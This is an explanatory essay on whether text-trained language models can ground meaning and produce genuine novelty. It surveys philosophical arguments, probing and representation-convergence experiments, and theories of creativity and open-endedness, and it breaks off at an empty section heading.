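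In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), Reto Gubelmann rejects the second premise on other grounds, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in its use. According to Floridi and colleagues, he holds that human feedback and similar training bring models into some of the rule-governed practices in which words have their meaning. They object that a participant in such a practice must be able to give reasons, make commitments and answer for them. A model that receives a bad score only has its weights adjusted, and in the Air Canada case the airline had to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

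Harnad makes a different objection in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, a published exchange with chatbots. He says that meaning and understanding are questions about cognition, and that how well a tool works is irrelevant to them. In his view, understanding still requires the ability to detect and interact with the referents of at least a minimum set of words.

Harnad's objection mostly restates his own theory of meaning. Gubelmann holds that meaning consists in taking part in a practice, and someone who accepts this will not be persuaded by the point that a model cannot pick up an apple. The objection from responsibility is harder for Gubelmann to answer because it appeals to norms, which his own account relies on.

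### A body without experience

Harnad adds in the same exchange that he thinks meaning also requires sentience, the capacity to feel, though he cannot explain why anything has it. Masi (2026) makes this requirement the central point of *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* He argues that a body, cameras, human feedback and a model of the world may improve what a system can do with words, but that none explains why a word should mean something to the system. He thinks it plausible that a word can do so only if the system has conscious experience, as a person does when tasting sugar.

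He illustrates this with Rubin's vase, a drawing in which people see either a vase or two faces. The ink stays the same while the interpretation switches, so the meaning cannot be in the pattern on the page. The example shows that a pattern needs an interpreter, but not that the interpreter must be conscious, because a program could also assign the drawing two descriptions and switch between them.

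Unlike the octopus argument, Masi's thesis applies to robots and world-connected models as much as to text-only predictors, if they are not conscious. It does not by itself cover every algorithm, because it leaves open whether a program could be conscious. Masi also holds that outside observation cannot fully capture consciousness, so in his view no performance could demonstrate that a machine was conscious.

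### From missing meaning to missing ability

Suppose the first three premises are true of some system. To show that this is a barrier to AGI, when AGI is defined by performance, one must also show that the system will fail at something people can do.

The bear attack was meant to be such a case. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reads the story as a claim that the octopus cannot cope with new information and unforeseen events beyond the text. The reasoning is roughly that people have described only some of the situations that can arise. In a new situation, the right answer depends on how things are, and someone who has handled sticks can draw on that experience. A system trained only on descriptions has to extend the patterns it found in them, and these will eventually mislead it.

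The last step is doubtful. B is not on A's island either, and he would receive the same telegram about the bear. He has handled sticks, but he has also heard far more than one conversation, and the story does not separate the effects of the two. A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing, much of it about animals, tools and weapons. If that writing contains what B knows about sticks, a model that extracts it can give A good advice, but it will fail on questions that depend on knowledge that never gets into writing. Its success depends on what information the text carries and how well the model extracts it. One could consistently hold that a model gives excellent advice about bears and that its words mean nothing to it.

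Piantadosi and Hill describe a harder test for the octopus, in which it must determine which object is a coconut. A text-only predictor certainly fails, but only because it cannot see. Once it has a camera, the remaining practical question is how much training it needs to connect "coconut" with what it sees.

Floridi and colleagues argue that developers can manage hallucinations but never eliminate them, because an ungrounded model cannot distinguish a plausible sentence from a true one. Unlucky statistics might lead a model to print "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", and the model cannot visit the tower to check. But most people who know where the tower is have not visited it either. They trust sources that agree, and a model can also compare sources, or use a proof checker for mathematical questions.

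Floridi and colleagues' definitions also do not make hallucination inevitable. A system that never asserted anything would always be sound, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A useful system has to risk being wrong, but AGI in the performance sense needs only to match people, who also make mistakes. Floridi and colleagues recommend better data, tools and verification to widen the range of questions on which models are sound. Their measure also counts some correct answers as failures. When the payment company Klarna's support chatbot correctly explained how to write some Python code, they counted this as a failure because Klarna's documents don't cover programming. By the same measure, a true observation that no reliable text yet supports would be a hallucination.

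Critics who say that missing meaning causes failures must say in advance which tasks a given class of system will fail, and withdraw the claim if such a system succeeds. They can always respond to a success by saying that the training text must have covered the case. Sometimes this will be true, and a check of the text may show it. But if they give this answer every time without checking, no result could count against them. They must also say what they expect to happen when developers add a camera or a verifier, since the octopus in the thought experiment had neither.

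Others hold that the argument is only about understanding. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* warns against treating Bender and Koller's conclusion as a specific defect of recent models. It describes a paper that cited the conclusion to motivate a new regularization technique (a way to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). The improved model was still trained on form alone, so the argument still applied to it. On this reading, the argument applies to every text-only model, however well it predicts, so whether a model makes mistakes is not evidence for or against the argument.

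Those who take this view have to accept that a system could do everything a person can do in writing and still mean nothing by what it writes. Such a system might count as AGI under a performance-based definition, but its lack of meaning could still matter for other reasons, for instance in deciding whether anyone has made a promise when a chatbot gives an assurance.

Masi distinguishes "functional AGI", which would behave indistinguishably from a person, from "phenomenal AGI", which would also have conscious understanding. Under this distinction, a machine without experience could perform every task. Yet he also cites models' weak common-sense reasoning as a sign that they lack true understanding. If a system without experience could reason as well as a person, weak reasoning is poor evidence that experience is missing.

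Harnad's position has a similar tension. In 1990 he took the blunders of existing programs as a symptom of ungrounded symbols. In the exchange about Gubelmann, he attributes many of the remarkable abilities of language models to biases in language that appear at very large scale. This explains how a model could succeed at written tasks without grounding. His theory still predicts that a text-only model will fail to recognise and handle things in the world, but it no longer gives much reason to expect failure at written tasks.

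The claim about extrapolation remains open, and thought experiments are unlikely to settle it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's proposal to examine models' internal representations for the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) already cites such evidence against the octopus argument, namely that networks trained separately on text and on other kinds of data develop similar internal structures. A shared structure could explain how a model handles a situation that nobody has described, though it would not prove that the model's words mean anything to it.

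## What experiments show about models' knowledge of the world

A model trained only on text might learn only which words tend to follow which, or it might also learn a *world model*, an internal representation of how part of the world is structured and changes, because this would make text easier to predict. Researchers can partly distinguish these possibilities by examining the numbers inside a network while it processes text.

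### Probes and interventions

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a vector that also reflects the words before it. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a particular fact from these vectors. The simplest kind is linear. Suppose that the name of city $i$ produces the vector $\vec h_i$ and that the city lies at longitude $x_i$. The researchers look for one vector $\vec t$ that makes the error

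$$\sum_i (\vec h_i \cdot \vec t - x_i)^2$$

as small as possible. They report the fit as $R^2$, which is 1 when every longitude is right and about 0 when the probe does no better than guessing the average. If the vectors have more entries than there are cities, a probe can fit even random numbers, so a fair test uses cities that played no part in fitting it.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered a map of the world, as well as dates, from a language model. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites the map as an example. In earlier work, researchers trained networks on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over their opponent's. The networks were given neither a board nor the rules, but probes could then recover which discs were where.

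A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, researchers in early experiments on Othello overwrote part of the network's internal state so that it represented a white disc instead of a black one. The predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is hard to explain if the network wasn't using its representation of the board.

Even a successful intervention is evidence only about the task the network was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network also uses the board when it learns a new task. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small set of labelled games, and examined its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that relies on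 the board should give those sequences the same label. Across the sets of labels, it should not consistently give different positions the same label.

They scored each network from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect) on treating identical positions alike and on telling different positions apart. One network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, and had been trained on 20 million games. It scored 0.70 on the first ability and 0.62 on the second. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had not improved either score.

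The networks seem to have kept only as much of the board as they needed. Different positions can permit the same moves, and the networks tended to treat such positions alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, the board it produced often had discs in the wrong places but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. This is compatible with the intervention results. Next-token training rewards a network for representing the board only where the next move depends on it.

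### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test in physics. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. It did this almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained them by a force between the planet and the sun,

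$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had arrived at something like Newton's account, it should learn to output this force from a small number of examples.

The model trained on planets' positions did not learn Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a sample of true forces, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. For one group of solar systems, the force came out proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and four other groups each gave a different formula. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain little information about that mass.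 But this does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Each token starts training with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network for a map of space, they got an $R^2$ of only 0.86 and considered the map too rough for computing distances.

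They then trained networks on coordinates given as plain numbers, adding a little noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. Without the noise, predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. When a network could use the last 100 positions, a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, the probe recovered the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

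Two positions are enough because, over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{|\vec r(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec r$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion at a constant velocity, and the last corrects for the sun's pull. A network that predicts well from two positions can hardly avoid computing that correction. Liu and colleagues also knew Newton's laws when they chose the number two, and a probe finds only quantities that someone has thought to look for. So the experiment doesn't show a network discovering gravity unaided.

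It does show that the original failure was not a fundamental barrier for this kind of network, since ordinary changes to the inputs fixed it. But the network with 100 positions made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law of gravitation. Both experiments test what a network extracts from raw observations by learning to predict them. Neither used human writing, which often states Newton's law outright, so a language model could have learned the law from textbooks and still be poor at extracting such laws from observations.

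### Convergence between text and images

For most subjects people write about, nobody can specify the correct world model to compare a network with, but researchers can compare a language model with a network trained only on images. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from.

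Their measure uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose vectors in a vision network were most similar to its own, then did the same for its caption in a language model. If three of the ten neighbours match, the score is 0.3. Unrelated representations would average about 0.01. The scores were well above chance and rose with the strength of the language model.

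*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with many more pictures, and the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both networks may match a car with another car because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision network's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that text and images lead to the same broad categories but different arrangements within them.

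They also found that the score stopped rising with recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to short, noisy captions. When they used detailed captions written by people, the match with a vision network still rose with a language model's score on a broad test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models), but not significantly with its score on mathematical word problems. The best pairs of a text network and a vision network scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks trained on the same kind of data. Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 pictures at a time, so the match could reflect agreement on broad categories alone. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, after a statistical correction, networks still agree on which items are neighbours,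 but little evidence remains that their overall arrangements converge.

Researchers disagree about why the match is only partial. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, find that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect the mismatch to persist at any scale. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) attributes much of the mismatch to next-token prediction. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to predict a representation of its data instead of the words or pixels themselves. A text JEPA with 109 million weights matched vision networks better than language models 660 times its size did.

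If Gideoni and colleagues are right, a text-only predictor will never arrange things the way a vision network does, however much text it is trained on. That would be a fundamental barrier to resembling a vision network, but general intelligence may not require that resemblance. Developers can also join the two kinds of network. Herbst and colleagues cite work that did this with small connecting layers and a limited number of captioned pictures. The combined system outperformed a well-known one whose text and image parts had been trained together from the start. This suggests that a language model given a camera might need fairly little training to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

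### Words for what people sense and do

Comparisons with human judgments can show what text conveys poorly about a concept. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared ratings of about 4,400 English words by people and by four models. The models kept replying to some questions that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked, for example, how much "human beings" experience a flower by smelling it.

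For each scale, they tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Domain | Example of a question | Comparisons in which models were on a par with people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | How arousing is "flower"? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do people experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
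| Motor | How much do people experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes in the sensory and motor rows. Its developers trained it on images as well as text, but trained its predecessor, GPT-3.5, only on text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to vision, and the strength of a scale's relation to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. Between two Google models, PaLM (text only) and Gemini (text and images), it explained 26%.

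Images probably helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and their makers have not published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed comparably to GPT-4, which weakens the case that images made the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor ratings may have been poor because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. Better data could fix the first problem without giving the model a body.

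The results are more favourable in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (2025), which reports that representations learned from text alone can fit human judgments and resemble patterns of brain activity. More recent models also rate words more as people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 751 nouns. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people.

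The same models did much worse when the question was open. Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to list properties or situations that came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models produced more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. Larger models were not reliably better.

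So the models can give roughly human answers about sensation and emotion when a question names these, but they don't bring them up as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues also found components inside some models that tracked sensorimotor and social content, and strengthening them made the models mention such content more often. This suggests that the models' open lists don't differ from people's simply because the models lack the relevant information. The difference might come from lack of experience or from training that favours dictionary-like answers, and the experiment does not separate the two.

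Controlling a robot would test motor knowledge more directly than rating words. Koepke and colleagues count robotics among the fields in which models trained only on text have succeeded. In such systems, the language model typically chooses the steps, such as finding a sponge and then bringing it, while other components handle perception and movement. Their success shows that text contains useful knowledge of what to do and in what order, but not that it contains the knowledge needed to grip a wet glass. Xu and colleagues point to RT-2, a model that combines vision, language and action, as a way to go further. But RT-2 also learned from other data, so its successes can't show what text alone provides.

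### Colour without sight

People born blind learn about colour mainly from what others say. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", almost identically. Blind children and adults also use colour words appropriately. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* says that blind people's knowledge of things usually learned about by sight strongly resembles that of sighted people.

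The resemblance is only partial. In brain studies, blind people's responses to words for things they cannot perceive, such as "rainbow", differed from their responses both to abstract words, such as "freedom", and to words for things they can perceive, such as "rain". *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artifacts whose colour has no function. Language may convey colour best when the colour follows from what a thing is or what it is for, since a listener can then connect it with other knowledge.

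These findings refute the idea that a person must see colours to know much about them. They don't show that a system with no senses could do the same, since blind people, as Harnad points out, have other senses to draw on. But Chlapanis and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models recovered some of the perceptual structure of colours from text alone. So at least part of what blind people know about colour, including which colours are similar, seems available without any senses.

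### Linking words to a scene

Most experiments so far concern what a network has stored after training. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how a network connects a word to the situation in which it is used. They used transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what is happening. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network had to learn that "book" in a description of the scene is related to "book" in a conversation.

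After training networks from scratch, they tested them on 100 nouns. In one example, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this", leaving the network to predict the next word. They compared the probability of "book" with its probability when the note mentions a toy instead:

$$G(\text{book}) = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(\text{book in speech} \mid \text{book in scene})}{P(\text{book in speech} \mid \text{another object in scene})}.$$

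If $G$ is positive, the right scene makes the word more likely. In transformers, $G$ grew steadily during training. At first, $G$ was largest for words whose two tokens often occurred near each other, but this relation later weakened while $G$ kept growing, so simple co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the effect.

Wu and colleagues traced the link to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some heads in the middle layers carried information from the object in the scene to the position where the network predicts its name. Switching these heads off raised the average error on the right word, $-\log p$, from 4.77 to 5.62, so the word's typical probability fell by roughly half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The link also appeared in Mamba-2, a newer design, but hardly at all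 in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a running summary and cannot look up an earlier item by its content.

The "scene" in this experiment was itself a text, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be seen as a study of how networks connect symbols with one another. They therefore repeated it with photographs and conversations about them, using a vision network that had never learned from text to turn each photograph into vectors. The effect was somewhat weaker, but transformers again developed heads that linked the part of the photograph showing an object to the object's name. Switching off these heads again raised the error.

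The photographs make this a test of a simple model connected to the world. The network learned which part of the picture went with which word from ordinary next-token training, without labels linking the two. It needed conversations by people who already knew the names, which a strict reading of the zero semantical commitment condition would rule out. Floridi and colleagues could also object that a photograph is just another representation, but the vectors depend on light from an actual object, and the intervention shows that the network uses them to choose the word.

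### What this means for the kinds of grounding

The evidence is strongest for relational grounding, the connections among words. Networks learn a great deal of structure from text, and some of it matches the structure of the things the text describes. Text also gives a model information about people's sensations and movements but none of its own, so it lacks part of what sensorimotor grounding requires. Images supply some of what is missing, and the network in Wu and colleagues' second experiment has a modest form of sensorimotor grounding.

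Referential grounding is harder to establish by looking inside a network. A model trained on fantasy novels might contain an accurate map of an invented country, and a probe could recover it just as well as a map of France. A map's connection to a real place, through the people who wrote the text or through the model's own sensors, must be what makes it about that place. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, because people's dealings with the world leave patterns in language that training turns into stable internal states. The interventions support the claim that models have such states, but whether this history is enough for reference is still a philosophical question.

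On theories that require an internal state to have the function of tracking something, the Othello results support the sceptics. Training seems to have given the networks' internal states the function of tracking legal moves, and they tracked the board only as far as that required. By analogy, a text-only predictor's states may track the world only where it affects the next word. Human writing depends on much more than a list of Othello moves does, so those states could still track a great deal. None of the experiments tests communicative grounding, which would require a model and a person to work out together what a word means.

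## What counts as genuine novelty

In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She warned readers that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. It could still work out a formula that nobody had ever worked out, provided someone gave it the right series of operations. Her objection was that the method came from people, even when the answer was new.

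Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace merely lacked evidence that the engine could originate anything. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, which could imitate any other digital machine if it had enough storage and speed and a suitable program. Lovelace's objection therefore holds for the engine only if it holds for every digital machine.

One variant of the objection is that a machine can "never do anything really new". Turing doubted that people could be sure of meeting that standard, since a person's original work may have grown from what a teacher once said or from well-known general principles. Another variant is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had guessed too hastily what they would do. He thought this second variant relied on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact sees all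 its consequences at once. If people did, a student who knew the axioms of geometry would have nothing to learn from its theorems.

However, surprise is a weak test of originality. Turing wrote a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn to predict its answers from earlier ones. The answers were unpredictable, but nobody would call them ideas. Turing came closer to describing originality when he compared minds to a nuclear reactor. In a small reactor, the disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. Similarly, one idea might lead a mind to a whole theory. Turing thought only a small proportion of human minds worked this way, and he left open whether a machine could.

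### Three kinds of creativity

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are new and valuable. An idea is *P-creative* (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and *H-creative* (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. If a child works out for herself that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, her idea is P-creative.

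She distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. *Combinational creativity* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory creativity* takes place within a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, such as a theory of molecules or a style of music. The creator follows the rules and finds something that nobody had noticed they allowed. *Transformational creativity* changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that the old rules excluded. Friedrich von Kekulé did this when he proposed that benzene was a ring, because the old rules allowed organic molecules to be only strings of carbon atoms. His proposal opened up a large new area of chemistry.

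Boden thinks that even the best artists and scientists mostly do exploratory work. She thought in 2009 that combinational creativity would be the hardest of the three for computers, because they could produce endless new combinations but lacked the knowledge to tell which were valuable. When Macbeth speaks of sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care", the image works because readers know that knitting can mend a torn sleeve. Language models have since learned a great deal of such knowledge from text, so this obstacle is probably much smaller now.

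Boden also answers the claim that computers can't be creative because they only do what they are programmed to do. A program makes certain results possible, but its programmer may not know what they will be. Harold Cohen, who wrote the drawing program AARON, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. He admitted that it used colour schemes he would not have dared to try. Cohen was judging his own program, so his praise is weak evidence of AARON's quality, but the example does show that a program can produce results its programmer would not have chosen himself.

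### Changing the rules as a search

Boden concedes that no sharp line separates exploration from transformation, because even a trivial change to a rule makes something possible that wasn't before. She would count small adjustments as exploration and judge case by case which changes are fundamental.

*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) makes Boden's scheme more precise. It starts with a universe $U$ of all possible concepts. A set of rules $R$ selects the conceptual space $C$ from this universe, a second set $T$ determines how a particular creator searches, and a third set $E$ determines how valuable each result is. Two composers who write in the same style but work differently share $R$ and differ in $T$. In the benzene example, $U$ contains both strings and rings of atoms, but the old $R$ admitted only strings. Kekulé replaced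 $R$ with rules that also admitted rings.

But one can also write down sets of rules and search through them. Boden reports Wiggins's objection that transformation is therefore just exploration at a higher level. She replies that the two differ because transformation changes some of the space's initial rules, while exploration changes none. Programs can also transform a space if they contain fixed higher-level rules that alter other rules.

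The two positions are compatible if one specifies the space. Kekulé transformed the space of carbon strings, but he was also exploring the larger space of all the ways to connect atoms. This matters for the novelty barrier because some critics argue that an algorithm can only recombine the basic terms its programmer gave it. Even a program that rewrites its rules does follow other rules that it doesn't rewrite. Turing made this point about machines that learn, and compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. But if nothing that follows fixed rules can produce genuine novelty, people may not be capable of it either, since thinking does not change the physical laws that govern a brain. Critics need to identify a level at which people can change the rules and programs cannot.

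Wiggins points out that a concept inside the existing space may be so hard to find that discovering it matters more than many transformations of the space's rules.

### Why noise and endless variants are not open-ended

Boden's categories apply to single ideas. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, instead define a property of everything a system produces over time. They call a system *open-ended* for an observer if its sequence of results is both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting result number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ results, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over chance. The sequence is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ such that

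$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

So whatever the observer has seen so far, there is always a result further ahead that is harder to predict. The sequence is learnable if seeing more of it helps, so that for all $t < t' < T$

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A machine that prints 100 random binary digits at a time fails this definition, although each of its strings has almost certainly never existed before. Once the observer knows that the digits are random, she gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. Measured by $-\log p$, as in next-token training, her error is about 0.69 per digit and 69 per string. The error per string will be the same for the millionth string, so the sequence isn't novel in the required sense. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise. Each switch may surprise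 the observer, but earlier channels don't help her predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

Endless variants fail for a similar reason to random digits. Suppose a program writes thank-you letters by choosing at random from a thousand names, a thousand adjectives and a thousand presents, which allows a billion different letters. Once the observer knows the template and the lists, her error is about 20.7 for every letter, and later letters are no harder to predict than the next one.

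Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that data. They accept that a large language model may seem open-ended to people, because no person can model its training text. They also concede that the argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data or users keep adding new material in their prompts. The argument therefore applies best to a text-only predictor that is neither retrained nor given new material.

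The main positive example Hughes and colleagues give is AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. During training, it kept finding new ways to beat strong human players, who could improve by studying its games. But it was open-ended only within Go. Another example is AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Since the definition requires endless novelty, no finite experiment can prove that a system meets it. Hughes and colleagues therefore also allow for systems that are open-ended up to some time limit.

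Whether something counts as novel also depends on the observer. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaGo's play, and a casual player would soon be unable to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as the most important, which makes sense if the question is whether machines can add to human knowledge.

### The vocabulary gap

New results don't show how a system produced them. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, argues that new output is not enough, and that a creative machine must also identify what is wrong with a situation, intervene, observe the consequences and revise its view of the problem. His ten requirements include ethical ones, such as living well alongside people. The ethical requirements may affect whether a machine deserves credit for its work, but a proof can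 be new and correct even if its author meets none of them.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, offer a criterion that is easier to measure, based on representational primitives. These are the basic concepts, variables or operations in which a system states its problems and solutions, such as entropy and the gene in science. Cao and Yang argue that current AI searches well among combinations of the primitives it has, but rarely adds a new one on its own. They call this the *vocabulary gap*.

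Their criterion for a useful new primitive assumes a language $\mathcal{L}$ for writing solutions, a family of tasks $F$ and a search budget $B$. For each task $f$, $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ is the length of the shortest solution the system can find within the budget, or infinity if it finds none. Adding the primitive $\pi$, whose definition has length $L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi)$, produces a larger language $\mathcal{L}'$. The primitive must satisfy two conditions. *Amortized compression* means that it repays the cost of its definition across the whole family:

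$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f).$$

*Feasibility extension* means that at least one task was out of reach before and is within reach afterwards:

$$L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f) = \infty \quad\text{but}\quad L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \infty.$$

The compression condition rules out labels that are useful only once, since almost any new symbol shortens the description of the case it was invented for. But a task that was previously unsolvable makes the right-hand side infinite, so if the new language makes every task solvable, any primitive passes, however long its definition. The condition works only if the sum is limited to tasks that were already solvable.

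Suppose a system writes solutions in binary symbols and can test one million candidates per task, starting with the shortest. Ten of its tasks have solutions of 18 symbols. The system can find all ten, because there are only 524,286 binary strings of up to 18 symbols. An eleventh task needs 30 symbols, which the system cannot reach because there are more than a billion strings of that length. Now suppose the same ten-symbol pattern occurs once in each of the ten solutions and twice in the eleventh. The system introduces a third symbol to stand for this pattern, and the definition takes 20 symbols.

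| | Without the primitive | With the primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | None | 20 symbols |
| Ten solvable tasks | 10 × 18 = 180 symbols | 10 × 9 = 90 symbols |
| Total for these tasks | 180 symbols | 110 symbols |
| The same total in bits | 180 bits | About 163 bits |
| Eleventh task | 30 symbols, out of reach | 12 symbols, within reach |

The totals are fairer to compare in bits, because a symbol chosen from three carries more information than one chosen from two ($\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits instead of 1). The primitive still saves about 17 bits, so it meets the compression condition. It also meets the feasibility condition, because the new alphabet allows only 797,160 strings of up to 12 symbols.

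A larger vocabulary also enlarges the search space. On another 18-symbol task where the new symbol didn't help, there would now be about 387 million strings of that length, and blind search would no longer find the solution. A good primitive has to help often enough to make up for this, unless the system can detect when to ignore it.

In this example, the primitive is only an abbreviation, so the system could write all the same things without it, at greater length. With a budget of a little over two billion candidates, it would solve the eleventh task in the old language. The two conditions therefore measure what is feasible in practice, and a system that fails to find such a primitive has not run into a logical impossibility.

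Machines can already invent primitives of this kind. DreamCoder, a program that learns to write other programs, solves a set of tasks and looks for fragments that recur in its solutions. It stores these in a library as new functions and uses them in later tasks. Cao and Yang regard this as a bounded case because DreamCoder's designers supply the formal language, the range of tasks and the means of checking the answers. They doubt that any current system could go much further. They think no current model that had never been trained on mathematics would form the concept of number from pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people, but they cite no test of this.

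In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician searched for interesting mathematical concepts by making changes to small programs. Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the way he had encoded the mathematics, because random changes to the programs often produced meaningful mathematical objects. Researchers can test this form of Lovelace's objection by changing the encoding to see whether the program still finds good concepts, or by removing a new concept to see whether the program gets worse at later tasks.

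How much the vocabulary gap matters for AGI again depends on how AGI is defined. Cao and Yang find it hard to call a system generally intelligent if it can't innovate on its own. Boden cites Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of calling AI a failure because it can't match the greatest human achievements. Very few people have given science a concept like entropy, so a machine could match a well-educated adult without doing so. But ordinary people form concepts that are new to them, and a machine that could never do this would lack an ordinary human ability.

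### A Go move, a proof and negative numbers

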